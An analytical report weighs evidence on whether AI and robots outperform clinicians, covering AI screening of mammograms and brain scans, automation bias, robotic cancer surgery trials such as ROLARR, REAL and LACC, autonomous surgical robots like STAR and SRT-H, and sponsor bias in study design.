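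The radiologists missed 12 haemorrhages and the AI missed 45, with no overlap between the two groups. Khoruzhaya and colleagues take this as evidence that people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. But the AI missed only 4% of haemorrhages, so if its errors were unrelated to the radiologists', we would expect it to miss about half a case among their 12, and finding no overlap is unsurprising. The experts may also have overlooked some haemorrhages that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

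AI assistance doesn't always improve results either. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite another study of brain haemorrhages in which radiologists' accuracy was above 99% both with and without AI. But IntuitionLabs describes a study in which radiologists found 96% of cases of unsuspected blood clots in the lungs with AI and 80% without it.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

The software had flagged all 12 of the haemorrhages that radiologists missed in Moscow, but the radiologists either didn't look at its results or didn't believe them. When false alarms are frequent, people can learn to ignore correct ones too.

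The opposite problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram-reading experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Very experienced radiologists were 82% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 46% accurate when it was wrong.

Experience gave more protection against AI errors in a study of brain aneurysms, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Both experiments took place outside normal work, and the aneurysm result is based on only 30 readings per group with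 AI and 30 without.

PRAIM found weak evidence of automation bias in real screening. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Among those tagged normal, they found 20 cancers in about 155,000 mammograms in the AI group and 25 in about 107,000 in the group without AI. At the rate found without AI, the AI group would have had 36. The difference is barely larger than chance would explain, but it is what we would expect if the tags made radiologists less careful. Even if the difference is real, it implies 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

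The alerts appeared only after the radiologist had made a first decision, which limits automation bias. MASAI also provides some evidence that relying on the software did not lead radiologists to miss many more dangerous cancers, since the AI group did not have more interval cancers.

### Extra cancers that may not matter

Some of the extra cancers found with AI may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Women with these cancers may undergo unnecessary surgery and other treatment. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which does not always become invasive.

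PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of that increase. The adjusted rate of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI's results are more encouraging. Of its 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the type most likely to progress.

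MASAI's totals are also consistent with overdiagnosis. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 65. The group without AI probably had many similar cancers that nobody had found yet.

How much the AI helped depends on whether those 65 cancers would have become dangerous. If none would have, excluding them lowers the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77%, only three points above the other group's. If all would have, and the other group had 65 similar cancers that it missed, that group's sensitivity was 62% and the benefit of AI was much larger than reported. The actual benefit is probably between these two extremes.

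The next screening round should help settle this, because if AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the same women. Neither trial has reported data on breast cancer deaths, and IntuitionLabs notes that differences in deaths typically take a decade or more to appear.

IntuitionLabs describes a Korean randomised trial of 911 patients in which AI raised the share found to have a lung nodule that needed attention from 10% to 17%. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during about seven months of follow-up. The trial was too small and too short to show whether finding the extra nodules helped anyone.

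### Countries that use one reader

More than 27 European countries use two readers for each mammogram, as do Japan and Australia, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. American screening programmes normally use one. The MASAI trial saved work mainly by removing the second reader, so an American hospital couldn't expect the same saving unless it let AI clear mammograms by itself.

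The effect on cancer detection could be larger or smaller in the United States than in Sweden. A second reader increases the number of cancers found by 6 to 15%, so AI has more room to improve on one reader than on two. AI-STREAM supports this, but its main comparison used breast specialists, and general radiologists read many American mammograms. American radiologists also recall a much larger share of women than Swedish ones do, so the effect on false alarms may differ.

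More than 83% of American facilities adopted an older form of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, without clear evidence that it helped. Later studies questioned whether it improved screening at all.

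## Do surgeons operate better with a robot than without one?

Surgeons with plenty of robotic experience probably get somewhat better results in rectal cancer with a robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery, though the evidence comes mainly from one large Chinese trial. In another trial, in early cervical cancer, more women died after minimally invasive surgery, some of it robotic, than after open surgery. Both trials compared surgeons using different tools, so neither can show that a machine outperforms a person.

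### What the robot adds

In open surgery, the surgeon works through one large cut. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon holds long, rigid instruments that pass through several small cuts, and usually watches a flat image on a screen. With a robot such as the da Vinci, the surgeon uses a console to control instruments that also pass through small cuts. The computer scales down the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremor, the instruments bend like a wrist, and the camera gives a steady 3D view.

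These features should help most in tight spaces such as the lower pelvis, which makes rectal cancer surgery a good test. But Silva-Vaz, Belo Cruz and Tralhão (2026) note in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* that the surgeon can't feel how hard the instruments press on tissue, and that published malfunction rates range from 0.4% to 4.6%. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully separate the robot's effect from the surgeon's.

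### No clear difference in ROLARR

ROLARR, the first large randomised trial of robotic surgery for rectal cancer, involved 471 patients and 40 surgeons in ten countries (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion*). The main outcome was conversion, which means abandoning the keyhole approach and making a large cut.

In the trial, surgeons switched to open surgery in 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 laparoscopic ones (12.2%). The odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so chance could explain the difference. There was also no significant difference in complications, bladder or sexual function, or how often cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue. Two patients in each group died within 30 days. Robotic operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average and cost about $1,100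 more, not counting the purchase and maintenance of the robot.

ROLARR was too small to show that robotic and laparoscopic surgery are equally good. Its planners expected surgeons to convert 25% of laparoscopic operations to open surgery and hoped the robot would halve that rate. The actual laparoscopic rate was 12.2%, about half of what they expected. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 690 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that lower rate, and about 1,700 to have the same chance of detecting the difference that ROLARR observed.

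Surgeons can't be blinded to the tool they are using, and patients in ROLARR weren't blinded either. The surgeon decides when to convert, and one who believes in the robot might persist with it for longer. This could bias the conversion rate, even though conversion is easy to verify and Jayne and colleagues consider it an objective outcome. Pathologists can examine the removed tissue without knowing which tool the surgeon used, so their findings are less open to this bias.

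### How experience changed the reading

To join the ROLARR trial, surgeons had to have done at least 30 minimally invasive operations for rectal cancer, including at least ten laparoscopic and ten robotic ones. The typical patient's surgeon had previously done 91 laparoscopic operations and 50 robotic ones. Every surgeon used both methods in the trial, so neither group of patients had better surgeons, but most had more practice with one method than the other.

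*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) estimated how the result varied with the surgeon's robotic experience. The last column of the table gives approximate conversion rates, calculated from the paper's odds ratios by assuming a rate of 12.2% with laparoscopy.

| Surgeon's earlier robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion, robot against laparoscopy (95% confidence interval) | Conversion rate with the robot |
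|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 (0.43–2.17) | 11.9% |
| 50 | 0.56 (0.27–1.18) | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.27 (0.08–0.84) | 3.6% |

In this model, the odds ratio roughly halves each time a surgeon's robotic experience doubles. Laparoscopic experience made almost no difference, which suggests the surgeons had already mastered laparoscopy but were still learning to use the robot. The main analysis had found no clear benefit for surgeons of mixed experience, but the new one suggests a large benefit for surgeons who have done more than about 70 robotic operations.

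The second finding is much less certain. It is based on only 47 conversions, and the link with experience was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The trial randomly assigned the tool used for each patient but not the surgeon's experience, so surgeons with 100 robotic operations may also have had more talent for the robot or worked in better-equipped hospitals. The model also assumes that all surgeons learn at the same rate. However, Corrigan and colleagues planned the analysis in advance and got similar results when they left out the most experienced surgeons.

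Surgeons' results in robotic rectal surgery level off after 15 to 50 operations, according to published estimates reported by Silva-Vaz and colleagues. ROLARR's minimum of ten operations is below all of these estimates. Results at a hospital buying its first robot should therefore be closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one.

### A better result in China

The REAL trial enrolled only surgeons who had completed their learning curve. Eleven hospitals in eight Chinese provinces treated its patients between 2016 and 2020, according to *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)*. The main outcome was locoregional recurrence, the return of cancer in or near the place where it began. The short-term figures below come from *Towards safer colorectal surgery worldwide*, and the three-year figures come from the European Society of Coloproctology's summary,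 *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026).

| REAL, 1,171 patients | Robot | Laparoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Conversion to open surgery | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Complications of at least moderate severity | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Locoregional recurrence within three years | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Alive without cancer at three years | 87.2% | 83.4% |
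| Alive at three years | 94.7% | 93.0% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The recurrence rates correspond to roughly 9 patients in one group and 23 in the other, or one fewer recurrence for every 42 patients. With so few recurrences, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 8% to 78%.

*Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* reports that REAL randomised 1,240 patients, so the analysis left out 69. At the trial's overall recurrence rate, those 69 would have had about two recurrences, which probably wouldn't have changed the result much. Patients in the robot group also reported better bladder and sexual function, but that result is less reliable because patients who know they had the newer treatment may rate their recovery more favourably.

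REAL compared the robot with laparoscopy, which may not be the best alternative. *Laparoscopic versus open surgery for rectal cancer* pooled two earlier trials and found locoregional recurrence in 5.6% of patients after laparoscopic surgery and 2.5% after open surgery. The patients in those trials had more advanced tumours than REAL's, so the 2.5% isn't directly comparable with the robot's 1.6%. But the robot may only be restoring the results surgeons had with open surgery before they moved to laparoscopy, and REAL can't show whether it improves on them.

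A systematic review by Gosavi, Smith and colleagues (2026), *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, supports REAL's findings, but 60% of the 1,952 patients in its four trials came from REAL. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 13 of every 1,000 robotic operations, compared with 31 of every 1,000 laparoscopic operations. Cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in 39 patients per 1,000 with the robot and 66 with laparoscopy. The review found no clear difference in complications after surgery or in overall survival.

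All four trials took place in China or South Korea. The review covered only tumours within 10 cm of the anus, so it doesn't include ROLARR, which accepted tumours up to 15 cm away. One of the four trials, South Korea's COLRAR, stopped early with 295 patients because it recruited too slowly. It found no significant improvement with the robot in how completely surgeons removed the tissue around the rectum.

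REAL's three-year results appeared in 2025, more than four years after the last operation. By then Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, had replaced the model used in the trial. Five-year results, which should give a better idea of the effect on survival, are still to come.

### Which patients get the robot

Hospital records contain far more robotic operations than trials do and often show a larger benefit. *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy* covers 1,284 Norwegian patients. Surgeons converted 2.1% of robotic operations and 9.6% of laparoscopic ones to open surgery. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.22, compared with 0.41 in the trials that Gosavi and colleagues pooled.

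Part of that benefit may come from surgeons choosing easier cases for the robot, just as Tesla's figures for FSD may partly reflect drivers choosing easier trips. In ROLARR, obese patients had nearly five times the odds of conversion of slimmer patients, so using the robot less often on obese patients would make it look better than it is.

The Norwegian researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but only for those in the records. A registry may not record how difficult the surgeon expected an operation to be, or how skilled the surgeon was. Bias can also make the robot look worse than it is. Silva-Vaz and colleagues describe RESET, a European study of 1,078 high-risk patients, in which surgeons used the robot on more advanced and lower tumours, which would have this effect.

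### Cervical cancer: adoption before the trial

A radical hysterectomy for early cervical cancer removes the womb and some of the tissue around it. Nearly 75% of these operations were already minimally invasive before a large randomised trial tested that approach, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*.

Earlier retrospective studies found less blood loss, shorter hospital stays, fewer complications and no loss of survival, and guidelines came to accept the approach on that basis, according to *Surgical Treatment for Early Cervical Cancer in the HPV Era*. But *Management of Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* notes that cancer outcomes were not the main objective of those studies.

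The LACC trial was designed to show that minimally invasive surgery was not inferior to open surgery. It recruited 631 women at 33 centres from 2008, and its safety committee stopped it in June 2017 because deaths were unevenly distributed between the groups, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. After four and a half years, an estimated 86.0% of the women in the minimally invasive group were alive without cancer, compared with 96.5% after open surgery. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4.7 to 16.4 percentage points.

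Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate differences, but the difference in this trial didn't shrink with longer follow-up. Houston Methodist reports that in the final analysis 90.6% of the minimally invasive group survived, compared with 96.2% of the open-surgery group, a difference of 56 deaths per 1,000 women. The short-term benefits in the earlier studies may well have been real, but they were weak evidence about whether the cancer would return.

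LACC provides less evidence about robotic surgery in particular, because only 50 of the 319 women in the minimally invasive group had it. NEJM Clinician reports similar results for robotic and laparoscopic operations, but 50 women are too few to be sure. For example, if seven of them had relapsed or died, the 95% confidence interval for their risk of relapse or death would run from 6% to 27%.

If robotic and laparoscopic surgery are equally risky, a trial comparing only those two would have found no difference and would not have shown that open surgery was safer than both. Two newer trials therefore compare robotic with open surgery. The American ROCC trial is due to include 840 women and finish in August 2028, according to GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*. The RACC trial, led from Stockholm, is due to include 800 (Karolinska Institutet's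 *Comparing robot-assisted and open surgery for early stage cervical cancer*).

### The US regulator's warning

On 28 February 2019, a few months after LACC's results came out, the FDA urged caution about using surgical robots for mastectomy (breast removal) and other cancer surgery. Fitzgerald, in *FDA Warns of Use of Robotic-Assisted Technology for Mastectomy and Other Surgical*, quotes the agency as saying that "limited, preliminary evidence" linked robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancer with possibly shorter survival. The FDA also said surgeons were using robots for purposes it had not authorised. A company can get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one, without showing that cancer patients live longer.

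Intuitive replied that the warning had confused surgeons and hospitals, and that the FDA had since clarified its position. The FDA updated the warning on 20 August 2021. The update, *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), repeated that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating breast cancer, and added that researchers were allegedly testing robotic mastectomy without the required FDA oversight. It also noted that robots were cleared for some operations that cancer patients commonly need, including hysterectomy. It is unclear whether the FDA has changed its position since then.

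In 2019 the agency also pointed out that studies of robotic cancer surgery showed either lower survival or no evidence of an improvement, according to RAPS's *FDA updates safety communication*. In the later REAL trial, rectal cancer recurred less often after robotic surgery, but the small difference in overall survival could still be due to chance.

### Testing an operation in stages

The IDEAL framework, which surgeons and research methodologists published in 2009, sets out how to test a new operation as it develops. It has five stages:

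1. **Idea:** a surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients and reports what happened.
2. **Development:** a few surgeons refine the technique on small numbers of patients and report every case, including failures.
3. **Exploration:** more surgeons use it while researchers measure learning curves and agree on the technique, the suitable patients and the outcomes to count.
4. **Assessment:** a randomised trial, where possible, compares the operation with the best current treatment.
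5. **Long-term study:** registries look for rare or late harms and for changes in how surgeons use the operation.

ROLARR's designers needed better information from the exploration stage. Corrigan and colleagues explain that little was known about the robotic learning curve when they set the minimum experience for surgeons, and that a stricter requirement would have made recruitment harder. In cervical cancer, minimally invasive surgery became routine before the assessment stage produced an answer.

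If the randomised trial starts early, many surgeons are still learning, and the new technique may look worse than it will once they have more practice. But if researchers wait until surgeons are experienced, thousands of patients may already have had an operation that turns out to be worse. Tracking each surgeon's experience during the trial, as ROLARR did, makes an early start more informative, but the trial then needs enough patients to compare beginners with experts.

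## Has an autonomous robot operated better than a surgeon?

A robot has stitched synthetic bowel with fewer repeated attempts than surgeons, and more evenly by one measure. There is very little evidence that any robot operates better than a surgeon on the soft tissue of a living animal, and no published trial seems to have tested this in people. The two best-known systems are the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews intestines, and SRT-H, which clips and cuts during gallbladder removal. Both choose their own movements, unlike the surgeon-controlled robots used in the cancer trials.

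### The first claim for STAR

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) describes the results of STAR's operations on pig tissue outside the body and on living pigs as "superior to surgery performed by expert surgeons". *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*, an announcement from Children's National, the hospital group where the team worked, says that this kind of surgery "outperforms standard clinical techniques".

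The task was an anastomosis, the joining of two cut ends of intestine. The intestine lay outside the body, where the team could hold it still. A near-infrared camera and a 3D camera located the tissue, and the software planned a straight row of stitches. The robot then placed the stitches one at a time while a person monitored each step.

People often had to correct the 2016 robot. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, reports that the robot completed only 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment. This is probably the source of the press claim that researchers stepped in about 40% of the time.

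The 2016 researchers also found no significant difference between STAR and the surgeons in misplaced needles, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). The claim of superiority therefore depended on other measures, such as even spacing and resistance to leaks, and on a person fixing two in five stitches. Leonard, one of the researchers, called STAR "the equivalent of a fancy sewing machine", which is a fairer description than the headlines gave.

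### STAR inside the abdomen

The 2022 version worked through small openings in the abdomen, where the bowel moves with every breath. It had one arm for the sewing tool and another for the cameras.

1. A surgeon cuts the bowel and hangs the two ends from threads, and the team puts fluorescent markers on the corners.
2. A neural network follows the markers and detects the pause at the end of each breath. The cameras map the tissue during that pause.
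3. The software proposes two rows of stitches about 3 mm apart, one of them with extra stitches at the corners. The operator picks one.
4. The robot places a stitch during a pause in breathing, an assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.
5. The robot takes a new image. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it suggests a new plan.
6. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool by a few millimetres and the robot tries again.

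The claim that this version beat surgeons comes from a test on synthetic bowel. STAR made five joins. For comparison, four surgeons from two Washington hospitals made eight, four by ordinary keyhole surgery and four with a da Vinci robot.

| Synthetic bowel | STAR | Surgeons with a da Vinci | Surgeons, keyhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 118 | 139 | 111 |
| Repeated attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
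| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 0.65 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average gap | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

STAR clearly needed fewer repeated attempts, each of which can damage tissue. But a person had to reposition the robot each time it missed, while surgeons corrected their own misplaced needles.

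STAR's stitch spacing varied least as a share of the average gap, but surgeons using a da Vinci were more consistent in millimetres. Saeidi and colleagues reasonably chose the relative measure, because the spacing of closer stitches tends to vary less in absolute terms. But a join is most likely to leak where a gap is too wide, and STAR probably left the widest gaps. A gap two standard deviations above the average would be 4.7 mm for STAR and 2.9 mm for surgeons using a da Vinci. STAR's wider spacing may not have been a disadvantage, however, because its stitches went deeper into the tissue and fluid flowed through its joins more smoothly.

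The statistics also make the result look more general than it is. Saeidi and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for several of these differences, which was possible only because they counted every stitch as a separate observation. If they had compared whole joins, five against four, the same type of test could not have given a p-value below about 0.016. Stitches by the same surgeon resemble each other, so the study is good evidence about these four surgeons but much weaker evidence about surgeons in general.

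### Four pigs against one

The researchers then used STAR on four living pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand for comparison. After a week, the team removed the joined section of bowel and raised the pressure inside it until it leaked or reached 1.2 psi, the highest pressure they tested.

| Pig | Leak pressure (psi) | Time (minutes) | Stitches | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 0.23 | 60 | 24 | 4 |
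| STAR 2 | 0.12 | 56 | 17 | 7 |
| STAR 3 | 1.2 | 66 | 24 | 11 |
| STAR 4 | 1.2 | 67 | 21 | 7 |
| Surgeon | 1.2 | 26 | 21 | 9 |

Two of the robot's four joins leaked at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. The robot also took more than twice as long. It placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt and the surgeon placed 57%, but chance could easily explain that difference. Healing and inflammation looked similar.

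These results don't show that the robot was worse either, because one operation is almost no evidence of what surgeons usually achieve. The researchers limited the number of animals for ethical reasons, and the hospital allowed its da Vinci to be used only on people. People also supervised the robot more closely than in the synthetic tests. For example, the operator approved each firing of the needle.

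Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, said that STAR had operated on four animals and "produced significantly better results than humans", according to Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance*. The animal data don't support that statement. In the paper, the researchers claim only that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks and on how open the bowel remained, while being highly consistent.

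Later reviews have repeated the stronger version of the claim. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* mentions the four pigs and then reports that STAR stitched more consistently than expert surgeons "in that controlled setting", but the comparison with several surgeons used synthetic bowel. Another review, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, says that STAR needs a person only to approve its plan, but omits the 29 corrections in the four pigs.

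### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

STAR calculates where to put each stitch from measurements of the tissue. SRT-H, which a team led from Johns Hopkins University introduced, learned by copying people. The team tested it on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes the duct and the artery with clips and cuts between the clips (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*).

The training data are now public. *ImitateCholec* describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours' worth, on organs removed from 34 pigs. Each operation has 17 tasks, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing a clip. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the people recording some of the demonstrations deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as just after a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

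The software has two levels, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article about the study. Every three seconds, the upper model processes the five latest camera images and outputs the next task in words. It also determines whether the robot needs to correct its position and, if so, outputs an instruction such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower model turns the resulting instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement by a da Vinci robot.

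SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight test organs, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. People loaded new clips and changed its tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon, but nobody adjusted its movements. In this respect it was far more autonomous than STAR.

The ability to recover probably made this possible. The upper model chose the right correction only 70% of the time in tests, but it could look again three seconds later and choose another.

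The robot succeeded on all eight organs, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 63%. High reliability is also harder to achieve when an operation has 17 tasks. If a robot succeeds at each task 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

### The comparison with one surgeon

Kim and colleagues also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon in a preliminary test. They altered the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs. The robot moved less than the surgeon, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower.

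Using the same organs made the comparison fairer, since neither side could get easier anatomy. But it also meant leaving out the clips and cuts, so nobody could check the most important outcomes, which were whether the clips would have held and whether the scissors would have damaged anything. The study compared the robot's movement and speed with one surgeon's, so it can't show which would have operated better.

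Some coverage claimed much more. The robot operated on an organ on a bench, but Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* says that it operated on a "lifelike patient" with the expertise of a skilled surgeon. The Robot Report calls the results comparable with an expert's.

### What the experiments left out

SRT-H and STAR each did one part of an operation, under conditions that removed many of the usual difficulties.

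- **Bleeding:** SRT-H's organs had no blood supply. It still worked well when the researchers added red dye to simulate blood, but dye doesn't keep flowing from a torn artery.
- **Movement:** STAR coped with breathing. SRT-H didn't have to.
- **Unusual anatomy:** eight pig organs are unlikely to include the scarring and inflammation that surgeons meet in sick people. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, also lists organs that look alike and tissue that shifts or changes shape.
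- **Complications and recovery:** the STAR team followed its pigs for a week. Removed organs can't recover or develop an infection.
- **Judgement:** people decided that each operation should happen. Neither robot had to recognise that it should stop and let a surgeon make a larger cut.

Other groups are working on some of the missing parts. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*, Oh and colleagues (2025) automated the step in which one arm stretches the gallbladder and the other cuts it away from the liver, also using organs removed from pigs.

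The assistant's work may be easier to automate than the surgeon's. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software controlled the camera view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in live trials. The view was consistently better than with a human assistant, and the reported workload was lower. This is a real advantage in live surgery, but it is over an assistant rather than a surgeon, and a better view is only indirect evidence that an operation is safer.

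### Humanoid robots with surgeons at the controls

In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had taken part in two gallbladder removals in living pigs. In one, a robot worked beside a surgeon, and in the other, a remote surgeon controlled two robots, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026). The robots were teleoperated, so they count as surgeon-controlled, like the da Vinci.

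But headlines gave the impression that the robots operated on their own. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) mentions the surgeons' guidance only in a caption. Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026) contradicts its headline in the next line, which says that skilled surgeons controlled the movements remotely. The headline of Diena.lt's *Humanoidiniai robotai pirmą kartą atliko paciento operaciją* (Lithuanian for "Humanoid robots operate on a patient for the first time") refers to a patient, although the robots operated on pigs.

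The robots in the experiment can hold ordinary surgical instruments and fit into an ordinary operating room, and they may be cheap enough for hospitals that can't afford a da Vinci robot. But they were slower than standard surgical robots and needed occasional recalibration, and the researchers think they are years away from use in patients.

### Predictions about robot surgeons

Elon Musk predicted on a podcast in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would soon surpass human surgeons. He said that by 2030 there would probably be "more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than human surgeons in the world (Fortune, 2026). Accounts of the podcast differ on the deadline. Fortune also gives a deadline of three years, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*, reports that robots could greatly improve medical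 care within five.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that Musk was "too optimistic" and that widespread use of robots for major surgery would be impossible for many years. Musk has also pushed back his dates for Optimus. In 2022 he suggested that production models could be available the next year, and in 2024 he gave 2026 as the date for selling them.

Robot learning is improving quickly, so slow progress in the past is only weak evidence against the prediction. SRT-H needed no human corrections, only three years after STAR had needed one for every three stitches in live pigs. A better argument against the prediction is that clinical evidence takes time. The REAL trial of rectal cancer surgery took about four years to treat its patients and then followed them for three more. Even if Optimus could operate well today, a similar trial would not show by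 2030 that it was better than surgeons.

### Steps that machines already perform

Musk supported the prediction by citing LASIK, in which a computer-controlled laser reshapes the eye to correct vision. He would not want even the best eye surgeon to do this with a hand-held laser. That preference is sensible, but surgeons don't aim these lasers by hand, so it isn't evidence that the machine outperformed them at a job they were doing. LASIK does show that patients will accept an automated step in routine surgery.

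Hip surgery offers a more direct comparison with surgeons. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, a historical review, says that ROBODOC, a forerunner of the bone-milling TSolution One, hollowed out the thigh bone for a hip implant more effectively than surgeons did and avoided common complications. This is probably the best example of a machine outperforming surgeons at a physical step in real operations. The result is narrow, though, because a surgeon approves the plan and watches the robot cut, and a well-shaped cavity doesn't guarantee that the patient will walk better or keep the implant longer.

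Saeidi and colleagues list other automated systems, including CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours under human supervision, and ARTAS, which is used in hair restoration. Bone and tumours inside the skull are easier targets than bowel because they hardly change shape between the planning scan and the treatment. Success on these targets is therefore weak evidence that a robot could operate on soft organs.

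Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, found the same in hospitals in September 2026. The newest da Vinci had just gained European clearance for force feedback, which helps surgeons feel the tissue but doesn't replace them.

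### What a first human trial would have to measure

The first trial in people should count how often the surgeon takes over, and why. If a robot did the clipping and cutting in 20 gallbladder removals and the surgeon watching never had to take over, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as 14%. The robot's results should also include operations that the surgeon finished, because otherwise handing over the hardest cases would make those results look better.

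A trial of gallbladder surgery would also need to measure injuries to the main bile duct, which can happen if the surgeon mistakes it for the duct that should be cut. Before clipping anything, surgeons try to prevent this by clearing away tissue until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, which is called the "critical view of safety." Independent experts could check on video whether the robot had this view in each operation. The trial should also record bleeding, bile leaks, repeat operations, and how patients are doing weeks later.

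Recovery speed alone would be a poor measure of whether a robot operated better than a surgeon, because a patient can go home quickly after gallbladder removal and still have a damaged bile duct. Early enthusiasm for the keyhole version of this operation came from immediate benefits such as shorter hospital stays, according to SAGES (2025), an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons.

To show that an autonomous robot operates better than surgeons, a future study should compare it with surgeons controlling the same robot manually. If an autonomous da Vinci did better than ordinary keyhole surgery, the improvement might come from its wristed instruments rather than its software.

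A trial comparing an autonomous robot with surgeons would have to be large to provide much evidence about rare injuries. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations. The robot would need about 1,000 operations without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If the robot doubled the risk, a randomised trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

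## Does it matter who pays for the study?

A trial with nearly 16,000 gallbladder patients would be expensive, and the robot's seller would be the most likely to pay for it. Company funding would be a reason to check the trial carefully, but not to dismiss it. In medicine, manufacturer-sponsored studies favour the product about a quarter more often than other studies do. In driving, a bigger problem is that the companies hold data nobody else can collect.

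### Shaping a result without falsifying it

A sponsor can influence a study through its question, design, conduct and analysis, through the choice of which results to report, and through "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Every number in the study can still be correct. A company that sells software for reading mammograms, for example, could do any of the following:

| Choice | What the company could do |
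|---|---|
| Question | Test whether the software helps a single radiologist, but not whether a second radiologist would help more |
| Comparator | Use general radiologists without earlier mammograms instead of specialists who have them |
| Outcome | Count cancers found at screening and not wait for interval cancers |
| Stopping date | Check the results repeatedly and stop when the software is ahead |
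| Control of the data | Release only the final sensitivity and specificity, so that nobody can try another threshold |
| Publication | Publish only the studies that went well |

A company that can choose when to stop a study after seeing interim results is more likely to report a difference that arose by luck. If the software is exactly as good as radiologists, a single test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the company runs the test at five evenly spaced points and can stop at any of them, the chance is about 14%.

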